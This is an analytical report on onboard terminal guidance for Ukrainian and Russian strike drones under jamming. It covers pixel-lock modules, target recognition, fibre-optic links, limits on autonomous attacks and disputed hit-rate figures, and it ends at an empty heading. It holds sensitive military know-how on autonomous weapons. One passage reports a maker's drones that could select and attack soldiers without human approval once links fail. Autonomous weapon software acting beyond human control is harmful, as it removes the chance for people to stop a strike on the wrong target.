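# Terminal guidance for strike drones under jamming in the Russia-Ukraine war, and the limits placed on it

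## How jamming cuts a drone's link and what onboard guidance replaces

Terminal guidance is the onboard steering of a weapon through the last part of its flight. Guided missiles have had it for decades. In the Russia-Ukraine war it has spread to cheap strike drones, because both armies jam the radio signals that pilots use to fly them. A drone that steers itself can finish an attack after losing the pilot's signal, but the pilot may then be unable to stop it. The drone may still be limited to an object that a person chose beforehand, a set area, a time limit, or a list of permitted targets, or there may be no reported limit.

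Most of the weapons concerned are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using the drone's own camera. They usually carry an explosive charge that destroys the drone along with its target. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine was producing 4.5 million a year by 2025 and using more than 200,000 a month that year. Small explosive drones now cause around 80% of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

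### An FPV attack and its weak point

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the six months that a former Slovak officer spent on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The typical single-use drone had four propellers, measured seven to twelve inches along each side and carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. It had no compass or satellite receiver, to save money. The pilot wore video goggles and navigated using knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually watched the same video alongside pictures from reconnaissance drones. In the best conditions, the strike came about 15 minutes after the request. Crews typically work some 10 to 15 km behind their own forward troops, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

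A remotely piloted drone depends on its link, the radio connection that carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Jamming uses radio noise to drown out the link or satellite navigation. It works best close to the target, mostly because the pilot's signal gets weaker as the drone flies on, while the signal from a jammer beside the target gets stronger. Early in the war, Russia's jammers needed trucks. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), reports that during 2023 they shrank to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, small enough for a single vehicle or soldier to carry.

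The ground can also block a drone's link. FPV radio needs a mostly clear line between the two antennas, and the ground blocks that line beyond a distance called the radio horizon. This distance shrinks as the drone descends, and hills and tall buildings shorten it further. A pilot can therefore have a good picture at height and lose it in the final dive, even with no jammer nearby. Jajcay's colleagues worked around this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting inertia carry it in after the signal was lost. This was much less precise against a doorway or a basement entrance.

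### How many attacks fail

The highest recent estimate is from Andrew E. Kramer's *New York Times* article *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026), which says that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail. Kramer blames jammers mounted on cars or carried by soldiers, and targets out of signal range. Taken literally, this attributes almost none of the failures to bad weather, faulty warheads or pilots who miss. He gives no source, period or sample for the number. Dasdan (2026) repeats it in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, in a discussion of arms competition.

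Jajcay's tally shows better results. In 43% of his team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. In roughly 10%, it hit but the charge did not go off. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about brought down about 3%, and interference from other drones brought down at least another 3%. Jamming or interference therefore caused close to two-thirds of the failures (about 37 of every 57). The remaining sorties would have to include dead batteries, collisions with trees and power lines, plain misses, and signals lost behind terrain, which he does not count separately.

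His success rate drops to between 20 and 30% if the total includes missions the team refused because of weather, technical trouble or known jamming. The failure rate is then 70 to 80%, which is closer to Kramer's figure. But this was one team in one active sector, and its success rate could be higher or lower than is typical. A mortar or dropped munition had already hit most of its targets, and a damaged vehicle is presumably easier to strike than a moving one. On the other hand, commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly running.

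*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a third estimate of the success rate, 10 to 20% without onboard navigation and 70 to 80% with it. The study draws on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. According to the Ukrainian commander-in-chief's figures in The Public's *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war* (2026), drone forces flew over 11,000 combat sorties a day in March 2026 and struck over 150,000 targets that month. Dividing targets by sorties gives about 44%, close to Jajcay's result, but the totals cover the drone forces as a whole, so they can't confirm a rate for FPVs.

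By these estimates, between just over half and nine-tenths of radio-controlled attacks fail, and much of that range comes from differences in what each author counts. Only Jajcay gives a visible count to support the figure, but it is at least a year old, and both jammers and drones have changed since.

### Ways round jamming, and their price

Crews can respond to jamming by switching to another frequency. Some drones switch automatically among many (frequency hopping), though Jajcay found this rare in 2024–25. Most FPVs used cheap analogue radios limited to a handful of channels. As many as a dozen teams might compete for those channels, and a crew could wait half an hour for its turn. Better radios cost more, and their advantage does not last because each side listens for the other's drone frequencies and aims its jammers at them, as Kostiuk and colleagues describe. Changing frequency also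 does not help when a drone loses its signal by dropping behind a hill.

A relay drone does help there by hovering between the pilot and the FPV and passing the signal on, but it requires a second aircraft that has to stay airborne and undetected. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, describes how Russia has been building on this idea with mesh networks, in which many radios pass signals along, and improved "mothership" drones that carry smaller ones forward. Russia's need for such links became more pressing on 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite service.

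Fibre-optic drones use no radio link. The drone unwinds a thin glass or plastic cable that carries commands and video, so jamming cannot affect the link, the radio horizon does not limit it, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The drone can wait beside a road for hours until a vehicle passes. But the cable makes the aircraft heavier, slower and harder to fly. It snags on obstacles and can tangle if the pilot circles or doubles back. Several operators Jajcay spoke to resisted using it.

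Fibre-optic cable also makes a drone more expensive. Jajcay estimated that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model. Since then, the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while a radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. The same article, from May 2026, describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. Yet by September, fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The Guard is one of several services, so both reports may be true, but the price of cable has not deterred every Ukrainian buyer.

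A pilot using a new frequency, a relay or a cable still flies the drone and can turn it away. Onboard guidance is meant to keep the drone on course after the link is lost. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a camera and a small computer that sit beside the drone's normal flight electronics. The pilot flies most of the way and hands control to the device for the final few hundred metres. The device also replaces some of the pilot's skill. CSIS found that soldiers learn to use drones with such functions in half an hour to a day, whereas the standard Ukrainian pilot's course in Jajcay's time took about five weeks.

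Some of the drawbacks are practical. Makers tune each system to a particular airframe, and crews cannot swap it in the field. The software also has to respond in the last seconds, when, as Kramer notes, drivers swerve and soldiers jump aside. Adoption also started small. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equaled about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

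The larger drawback of onboard guidance is reduced human control. CSIS reports that recognition software once worked at about 300 metres from the target, but by early 2025 it worked at 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The added range helps against jamming, but it can also lengthen the part of the flight when nobody can call the drone back.

### Four functions that software can take over

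People call all of this "autonomy", but in Ukraine the word often means only that no one is on board. CSIS found no Ukrainian law or policy that defined the term, so it is more useful to ask which job the software does.

Navigation gets the drone to the right place without a pilot's commands or satellite signals. Target recognition sorts objects in the camera image into categories learned in training, such as tank or fuel tank. Target choice determines which object the drone will attack. Final steering, or terminal guidance, brings the drone onto that object. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* draws a similar distinction and adds that drones with such functions still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

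A drone can steer itself through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has chosen. The pilot places a cursor on a truck, for example, in the video image to start a pixel lock, and the software then follows that object or spot in the picture, even after the link fails. The simplest systems track visual contrast and need no training on examples, Kostiuk and colleagues explain. Such software cannot recognise a truck and would follow a haystack just as well if the pilot marked one. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike of roughly this kind, though with AI identification as well, in which the link was patchy and the lock held as the drone dived on a vehicle.

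Some attacks don't even need a target lock. In March 2024, the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko shared videos of drones that hit a tank and a car after losing contact with their pilots. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* pointed out that an autopilot holding the last course could have done the same, since neither target was moving. Video of a hit therefore does not show how much the software contributed.

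Target recognition can also be used without terminal guidance. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that Kostiuk and colleagues describe, can identify up to 64 types of military target and send their coordinates for others to strike. The important change comes when software recognises several objects and picks one without a person confirming the choice. The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon begins at roughly the same point. CSIS found in March 2025 that people still made this decision, but that is harder to assume given the systems reported since then.

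Prototypes of onboard guidance existed by 2023 at the latest. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* reports that by 6 January 2024 a Ukrainian analyst had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with automatic target acquisition at the front. The Ukrainian videos followed in March 2024, the same month a Russian prototype with a 10 km coil of optical fibre appeared. During 2024 Ukraine also began buying its 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, and in November Russia began expanding its production of fibre-optic models. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a locked target without further human involvement, according to reporting that Dasdan cites. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry opened millions of combat videos to companies that train targeting software. In May the Azov Corps published footage of its Hornet drones,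 which can engage targets semi-autonomously, hunting supply vehicles up to 160 km behind the front.

### Three limits on a drone that nobody can recall

An abort breaks off an attack already begun, either on an operator's order or by a rule in the software. The operator's order needs a link, so once jamming has cut it, only limits people set beforehand can restrain the drone. In a pixel lock, that limit is the chosen object, for as long as the software keeps tracking it. A drone that looks for its own target needs other limits, and three of them recur in the cases.

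A search area is the area within which a drone may look for a target by itself. It limits where the drone can do harm, but doesn't restrict what it may hit inside the boundary. A drone that misjudges its own position will also misplace the boundary by the same amount, which is a risk under jamming because jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the drone's link.

A time limit ends the attempt after a set period. It is usually a lock timeout, after which the drone must give up a lock or the search for one. The limit also caps how far the drone can travel. At an illustrative 20 metres a second, it can cover at most 600 metres in 30 seconds. A short limit also gives the scene less time to change after a person last looked at it. The limit does not determine what the drone does when time runs out, and it does not protect people below if the drone then dives blind.

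A target class is a category of object that the software is trained or permitted to attack. It can rule out whole kinds of object if the recognition is accurate. But classes are based on appearance, so a "truck" class includes both an army's supply lorry and a grocer's delivery lorry. The search area or a person has to separate the two beforehand.

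## Underdog and Bumblebee: the pilot chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack

The strictest of these limits allows a drone to attack only a single object that a person marked before the link failed. Two systems in wide use in Ukraine work this way. Underdog is a small module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. Bumblebee is a complete quadcopter (a drone with four propellers) from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), by C. J. Chivers for The New York Times, is the fullest account of both and draws on 18 months of visits to arms makers, test ranges and front-line units.

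### An Underdog attack, step by step

NORDA's founders had worked in IT and first assembled FPV drones for the army as volunteers. In *Automate the operation of drones. How the Ukrainian startup Norda dynamics works* (Tkach, 2024), co-founder Dmytro Vovchuk said that soldiers blamed most of their drone losses on jamming and lost video. In 2024 the company addressed this with software that drone makers installed during assembly. The software added $50 to $100 to the cost of each drone, far less than a long spool of optical fibre would, and the company had sold 10,000 licences by that September. Underdog, a separate box that does the same job, grew out of this work.

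An attack with Underdog starts like any other FPV flight, with the pilot flying by hand almost all the way to the target. If the link fails during this stage, the module cannot complete the attack because it has nothing to steer towards. Vovchuk described a mode for that situation, in which a jammed drone climbs to a set height, flies over the jamming and restores contact. This mode returns control to the pilot and does not start an attack.

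Near the target, the pilot places a square cursor over an object in the video, such as a building or a car. A small window opens with a stabilized close-up, which gives the pilot the best chance to check what the object is. If the pilot is satisfied and selects pixel lock, Underdog takes over the steering and the drone dives. The pilot can still watch the dive, switch back to manual flight and turn away while the link holds, but the drone continues its dive if the link fails.

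Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a similar sequence in combat, based on a video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from another Ukrainian drone. The display shows a lost signal several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. By 1:02, the drone has a lock and the on-screen text has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". Confirming the target took about six seconds at most, though the pilot may have been studying it for some time before the menu appeared.

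Like Underdog's, that drone's attack could fail if jamming cut the link before lock-on. The drone also couldn't aim at a particular weak point on a vehicle or fortification, which matters against armour. A skilled pilot with a working link can pick out such a point and adjust the aim until impact.

### How following an image patch differs from recognition

The simplest tracking software follows an object without identifying what it is. When the pilot starts a lock, the software saves a copy of the pixels under the cursor. In the next video frame, it searches nearby for the patch that best matches the copy and takes that patch as the object's new position, which the drone then steers by. As the drone gets closer, the object grows in the picture and its outline changes, so the software has to update the copy.

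Target recognition software is trained on categories of objects, so it can propose targets before the pilot marks any. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* describes an early example from April 2024, when the Ukrainian volunteer engineering group Wild Hornets published video from a test drone. The software outlined people in green in a mode labelled "PREPARE". Once a person was in the cross-hairs and the lock began, that person's outline turned red and the label changed to "TRACKING". The group said the operator selected the target with a button on the remote control.

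Tracking and recognition can fail in different ways. A tracker can slip from the chosen car onto a similar car beside it, or onto the road, and the drone will then dive at the wrong spot just as steadily. Recognition software can misidentify an object, but it provides some check on whether the object still looks like a vehicle. A designer can combine the two, using recognition to propose an object and tracking to follow it.

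Tracking has an advantage at long distance because it needs only a patch of the image that stands out from its surroundings, while recognition needs enough detail to tell a truck from a bus. In InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026), Nazar Bigun, the physicist who co-founded NORDA and now runs it, said the company's guidance for aeroplane-type drones could lock onto moving targets much farther away than recognition models usually can. He has a product to sell, but the claim fits how the two methods work.

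Accounts differ on how much trained software Underdog contains. Chivers writes of "extensively trained software". In *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Bigun prefers to call his company's products autonomous control systems, to which a recognition model may be added as one component. In both accounts, a person designates the target in the existing Underdog.

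### The field trial

Chivers watched NORDA test the module in western Ukraine in the summer of 2025. The company's technicians sent out an S.U.V. with a driver. Janusz, a Polish test pilot, sat in a van and flew an unarmed FPV drone up to about 60 metres, less than a mile (1.6 km) from the S.U.V. He put the cursor on the vehicle, checked the close-up and selected pixel lock. The word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner, cross-hairs settled on the middle of the vehicle, and he lifted his hands from the controller.

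The drone went into a slow dive and within seconds had almost reached the moving car's windshield. Janusz switched back to manual flight and banked away. He climbed to more than 150 metres, marked the car again and let the drone accelerate into another dive, again breaking off at the last moment. This time it passed so close that the car's radio picked up the whine of its motors. The driver spent the next half-hour trying to shake the drone off, but turning made no difference once it had a lock.

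Chivers points out that this was an easy test. The car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. The drone never lost sight of it, and the software did not have to track it among passing or parked vehicles. Chivers also doesn't mention any jamming. The company ran the trial with its own pilot, and because he pulled out of the dives to spare the car, the trial could not show how precisely the drone would have struck. It does show fairly well that Underdog could follow a turning vehicle through repeated dives in good conditions.

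A Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that terminal guidance sometimes works adequately, but that a gust of wind near the ground can carry the drone off course. He said the software cannot decide to make a second pass, as a pilot could after a miss. The 13th Khartia Brigade is one of the better-equipped units of Ukraine's National Guard. A captain who brings new technology into the brigade and other technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That comparison is less relevant under jamming, though, because the skilled pilot may have no link to the drone.

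### From 400 metres to 2,000

The first Underdog modules could take over at up to 400 metres from the target. Chivers reports that the lock range had reached 2,000 metres by summer 2025, with the fifth version of the software. The module had also progressed from stationary targets to moving ones. More than a year later, InternetUA still gave 2,000 metres as the limit for moving targets, and only in favourable weather, so the range of the standard product seems to have levelled off.

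A longer lock range lets the pilot hand over control before jamming or the ground cuts the link, but the pilot then has to choose the target from farther away. A car looks much smaller on the screen at 2,000 metres than at 400, and the close-up window can enlarge it but can't add detail the camera did not record. Chivers does not report the distance at which crews usually start a lock in combat, so 2,000 metres is better read as what the module allows than as common practice.

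By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units in the east. Its early list of hits included artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank. In September 2025 Mezha, a Ukrainian technology outlet, reported Bigun's statement that the company's modules had been used in combat tens of thousands of times. Both figures come from the company, and neither is a count of successful attacks.

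Fifty thousand modules is a lot for a young company, but at the rate Ukraine was using FPV drones in 2025, they would have lasted about a week. This helps explain why Bison said that year that he and his colleagues had not seen such systems in widespread use. Units received the new equipment unevenly, and many soldiers had never worked with it.

### The attack at Borysivka

Chivers's article opens with an attack on Borysivka, a tiny village beside the Russian border, then under Russian occupation. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of the village. A Ukrainian pilot tried twice to hit the warehouses with ordinary explosive quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. Lipa, another pilot, and Bober, a navigator, both from the Khartia Brigade, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee.

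With the drone high above the village, Lipa pointed one of its two cameras at the eastern side of a building. Bober checked the picture against a digital map and agreed that this was the target. "Locked in," Lipa said, and released the drone with a switch. The drone lost its connection with the crew on the way down, but it kept adjusting its own heading and speed until it hit an outside wall of the building and exploded. Another drone sent back live video of the result.

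The crew had wanted to kill the Russian team or drive it off. The explosion damaged a wall, but nobody knew whether it had hurt any soldiers. Lipa expected the team to move, and Chivers concludes that the attack had made the position untenable, though he reports no later check.

The attack is better evidence on jamming, because two drones that needed a link had failed at the same place and one that could work without it got through. But a building is an easier target than the car in NORDA's trial, because it does not move. As with the videos from March 2024, a drone that held its last course might also have hit the target, though Chivers describes continuing corrections to speed and heading, which makes that less likely.

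Bober could use the map to confirm that the building in the video was the one where the surveillance drone had seen activity. Neither tracking nor recognition of the building's shape could have confirmed this. The map could not show whether the Russian team was still inside, so everything Lipa and Bober believed about the people there came from the earlier observation.

### Bumblebee's record and the Russian reports

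Several Ukrainian brigades began testing Bumblebee in combat in the winter of 2024–25. A test pilot who flew it near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine, told Chivers that his team gave it steadily harder targets while the maker's engineers stood by to help. An early attack hit the entrance to a root cellar where Russian soldiers were sheltering. In January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving supply truck behind Russian lines. In April two Bumblebees attacked an armoured vehicle with a jammer and a thick anti-drone covering. The vehicle kept moving after the first hit, and the second immobilised it.

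By that spring Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights, according to a sales pamphlet from the manufacturer, the American company Perennial Autonomy, that also advertised a direct-hit rate above 70%. Pilots told Chivers that they had flown thousands more since. Tens of thousands of Bumblebees had been delivered to Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces by April 2026, according to a source close to the company who did not disclose the period (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). If the figure is right, Bumblebee went from a trial to a standard weapon in little more than a year.

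Bumblebee had no night cameras, so crews could fly it only by day. Serhii, a Khartia pilot and technical consultant, had tested 15 semi-autonomous attack drones and rated Bumblebee the best. He said that only professional pilots could fly the early ones. Later, a beginner could fly it. Crews valued the drones enough to keep them for important missions, mainly hunting artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines.

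Two days after the April attack on the armoured vehicle, the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a drone manufacturer outside Moscow, issued findings on a Bumblebee that had come down near the front. The center nicknamed the drone "Martian" because it assumed the design came from the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars. According to the findings, the drone could operate in complete radio silence and fly complicated routes without satellite navigation, or even without a human pilot.

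A month later the Novorossiya Assistance Coordination Center, an ultranationalist organisation that trains and equips Russian soldiers, published a 49-page analysis by Aleksandr Lyubimov, who organises combat-drone exhibitions. He had found a photograph of a broken Bumblebee that someone had retrieved from the rubbish at a Michigan National Guard site, and suspected an American connection. He wrote that no effective countermeasure existed or was likely soon. He also thought that the drone was poorly protected against weather and full of "childhood flaws", and that Ukraine was probably still testing it.

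These reports are useful because their writers had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon. Their description of the Bumblebee's resistance to jamming also matches accounts from Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv, who said that the only sure way to stop one was to shoot it down. But Lyubimov's organisation equips troops and he runs drone exhibitions, so he may have benefited from alarm about the drone. The reports are weaker evidence about who picks the target. A wreck can show that a drone had a capable computer and good cameras, but not whether a person marked the target on that flight. From the ground, a drone that flies without radio signals after a person has chosen its target can look like one that never had a pilot.

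Ukrainians who use Bumblebee told Chivers that its engineers had not programmed it for full autonomy and that a person must designate each target before the attack. Rozouvan's source says the same. The drone's target recognition draws bright green squares around foot soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones in the pilot's video, often before the pilot has noticed them, and the pilot chooses among them.

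### What bounds the two drones

The main limit on both systems is that the drone may attack only one object, which a person must choose within lock range. A drone that keeps its lock is not permitted to look for another target if the chosen one turns out to be empty, already destroyed or harmless. This restriction makes a particular person answerable for the choice of target in a way that giving the drone an area to search does not.

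It also restricts which object the drone may hit, but not where. A building stays where the crew found it on the map, but a truck can drive on. If it turns into a village street or pulls up beside a bus, a drone with a good lock will follow it there. NORDA's trial demonstrated this ability. The pilot judged what the car was and where it was at the moment of the lock, and the judgement about location is likely to become outdated first.

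The pilot has to judge whether the object under the cursor is a lawful target. At one point in the trial, Janusz turned the drone toward his own van, and the system briefly offered him a pixel lock on himself before he steered away. The episode showed no sign of a filter for target class or a check that separated friend from enemy. It can't rule out a class filter, since one that accepted any vehicle would have allowed both the van and the S.U.V. But the pilot's window also works on buildings, and InternetUA says the operator of the basic Underdog finds the target by eye and places the marker by hand, with recognition added only in a new version.

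NORDA was preparing that version for release in November 2026. Its software recognises nine target classes and highlights matching objects on the screen while the link is working. The operator can switch between them, and the pilot must approve the strike. NORDA trained the software mostly on real combat footage, including material from Ukrainian state-backed collections, with a small share of synthetic images.

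InternetUA describes the nine classes only as a way to find targets. Like Bumblebee's green squares, they help the pilot notice a vehicle but don't stop the pilot from marking something outside the list. They would be a tighter limit if the software refused to lock onto anything else. They may weaken the human check a little if a hurried pilot comes to trust a highlighted outline more than an unmarked shape. No published trial of either drone has measured that effect.

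Vovchuk told Tkach in 2024 that he also wanted a drone that could fly deep without contact with its pilot and automatically hit an object in a predetermined sector. In November 2026 Bigun said that combining target recognition, terminal guidance and navigation without satellites would allow fully autonomous strike missions, which NORDA hoped to begin in early 2027. Drones on these missions would be limited to an area and a list of target classes rather than to one object the pilot had marked, though much of the equipment would be the same.

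### Losing the power to abort

Advocates of human control usually want a trained person to approve every target and, ideally, to be able to abort the strike afterwards. Lipa and Bober approved the target at Borysivka, but they could not abort the strike once the link failed. From then on, the attack would fail only if the drone missed, broke down or was shot down. Chivers does not say how long the link lasted after the release, or whether Lipa could have taken back control before it failed.

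The other drone was still filming the building after jamming cut the Ukrainians' control of the Bumblebee. If a villager had walked up to the wall during the dive, the Ukrainians watching the video might have seen it happen, but they could not have turned the Bumblebee away.

NORDA's trial makes the override look more reliable than it would be in combat. Janusz broke off his dives in the last moments, close to the ground and the target, when a jammer or a hill is most likely to have cut the link. An override can prevent a mistake early in the dive, but crews can't count on it near the end.

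A pilot can also fly Bumblebee over the internet, as Lipa did in the Borysivka attack. This protects pilots by letting them stay far from the front. Chivers reports that during a visit by Schmidt to Kyiv in the summer of 2025, a Khartia team hit a Russian military van from about 300 miles (480 km) away. When a pilot flies this way, an order to abort has to cross the internet to a ground station and then travel by radio to the drone, and either link can fail.

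Artillery shells can't be called back either, and Chivers notes that satellite-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs have often hit the wrong places and killed civilians. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link may crash with its explosive wherever it happens to be, so a drone that continues to the object its pilot chose could well do less unintended harm. But I expect the comparison to vary with the target. A drone locked onto a truck can follow it away from a crossroads, which a shell can't do. If the target is a fixed building that was recently observed, losing the ability to abort leaves the drone's pilot in much the same position as an artillery crew. If it is a vehicle on a busy road, the one person who could have seen that the scene had changed can no longer intervene.

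One of the Bumblebee test pilots told Chivers that people should keep "the final judgment". In an attack like the one at Borysivka they do, but that judgment is final only in the sense that nobody can change it once the pilot hands control to the drone. The quality of the attack then depends on how good the picture was, how recent the intelligence was and how long the pilot waited before doing so.

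The loss is more serious when software has also picked the target. The founder of X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, told Chivers that it had developed quadcopters that could attack Russian soldiers with or without a person's approval. He said remote pilots could abort a target the software had selected, but might be unable to when communications failed, and the drones could then hunt alone. Chivers could not establish whether any had done so. A Bumblebee that lost communications would still be flying at the building that Lipa and Bober had picked.

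## The TFL-1 module and the evidence on hit rates

Much of the published evidence on the hit rates of guided drones is about TFL-1, a competitor to Underdog made by The Fourth Law. Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded the company in Kyiv in late 2023. His earlier company, Petcube, sold pet cameras, and its team had switched to battlefield cameras under the name Odd Systems. The Fourth Law and Odd Systems announced a merger on 1 December 2026. Stanislavova (2026), in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, reports that drones from about 200 manufacturers have carried their products.

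As with Underdog, the pilot picks the target and the drone can finish the attack without a link. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan, November 2025), a summary of reporting by Le Monde, says the module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and costs $50 to $100. By July 2026 the distance had doubled. DroneXL (2026) reports that the operator of a drone called Kolibri can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. At an illustrative speed of 28 metres a second, the longer distance increases the guided dive from about 18 seconds to 36. Under heavy jamming, the pilot may be unable to abort at any point in the dive.

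### Whether the armour mode is a limit

The module has three colour-coded modes. Green is manual tracking, red is AI targeting, and blue is an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured targets. Velhan doesn't explain what changes in blue mode. The software might lock onto only armour, which would limit what the drone may attack, or it might follow armour more reliably.

Other accounts of the module support the second reading. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed picture and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck and the module took over. One algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline as it moved. By that description, the network helped track the truck, but the pilot alone had decided that it was a target. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Azhnyuk similarly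 claims that software that recognises a vehicle can keep tracking it through shadows or tree cover, where a lock on a patch of pixels might fail.

The pilot also appears to be able to switch between the colours. If so, a pilot who wanted to hit a van could switch to red, even if blue rejected everything but armour. Blue mode could still restrict what the drone hit after the link failed if the software dropped any target that no longer looked like armour, for example when the lock slid from a tank to a shed. None of these accounts mentions such a rule.

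An armour-only rule would protect civilians better than most limits on target class, because civilians are rarely in armoured vehicles. It would also require little of the software. Kate Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that recognition software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

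Velhan reports that TFL-1 works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian troops cannot put a captured module on their own drones.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that, according to preliminary results, one brigade's drone hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with TFL-1. The article does not name the brigade or give the number of flights, the period, or the targets.

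More generally, the company claims that its module multiplies the number of successful missions. In July 2025 it advertised two to five times as many, at a 10 to 20% higher cost per drone, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* and UNITED24 Media. By mid-September the claim had narrowed to two to four times, as Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reported when mass production began with the drone maker Vyriy. Smith's *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (2026) repeats that range in April 2026 for another company's aircraft. The range appears again that July in razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* and in December in Stanislavova.

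All these articles repeat the company's own figure. Over more than a year, the lock distance doubled and many more units adopted the module, yet the figure did not change, so it is probably a marketing claim that nobody has recalculated. Its fourfold upper end may even come from the one brigade's result, since 80 is four times 20.

The possible improvement also depends on the crews' earlier hit rate. A fourfold rise is possible only for crews that used to hit 25% of the time or less, since a hit rate can't exceed 100%. Jajcay's team hit 43% of the time without guidance, so its rate could have risen by a factor of about 2.3 at most.

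The CSIS figures have the same problem. CSIS says the increase it reports, from 10–20% to 70–80%, makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but going from 10% to 80% would be an eightfold rise. Its interviews with front-line operators also show that success rates varied widely among crews. Missions with cheap FPV drones mostly succeeded 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled operators typically reached 30 to 50%. For the skilled group, reaching 80% would be a 1.6- to 2.7-fold improvement.

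The 80% figure also began as a forecast. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that AI-operated FPVs could achieve hit rates of around 80%, when most units were hitting 30 to 50%. Abto Software, a rival maker, advertises 80 to 90% on its sales page, *AI-based precision targeting assistance*, but doesn't say what sample the figure is based on. The agreement among these numbers is weak evidence for any of them. For instance, CSIS interviewed Azhnyuk, so its estimate and his may not be independent.

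### Ten out of ten, then about ten out of twenty

Two front-line units have reported numerical results for TFL-1. One fired ten drones in a trial and all ten hit, including those aimed at targets in "radio shadow", where the pilot's signal does not reach. The unit ordered 30 more modules. The 412th Nemesis Brigade then bought 100 for its sector between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske, and a pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of its first 20 strikes had succeeded. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the same two results.

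These samples are too small to establish the true hit rates precisely. Ten hits out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 70%, and ten out of twenty with anything from about 27 to 73%. But if Nemesis's true rate had been 80%, it would have had only about a three in a thousand chance of doing as badly as ten in twenty. If the pilot remembered correctly, the brigade's true rate was therefore almost certainly below 80% at that stage. Its crews may have improved with practice.

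A 50% hit rate is much higher than the 10 to 15% that ordinary operators described to CSIS, but only slightly higher than Jajcay's 43% without a module.

Reports from 2026 contain more about reach and sales than about hits. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that onboard guidance, which reached FPVs on a large scale in 2025, has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kramer's estimate, from the same year, that nine in ten strikes fail, or with the National Guard's move to fibre-optic drones despite the price of the cable.

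Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, reported in a November 2026 article on the Guard's use of drones that the frequency of hits had doubled that year and the frequency of destroyed targets had more than quadrupled. "Frequency" may mean hits per day rather than per launch, and the Guard had changed much of its fleet in the meantime, so the increases can't be attributed to onboard guidance alone.

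### What a fair comparison would need

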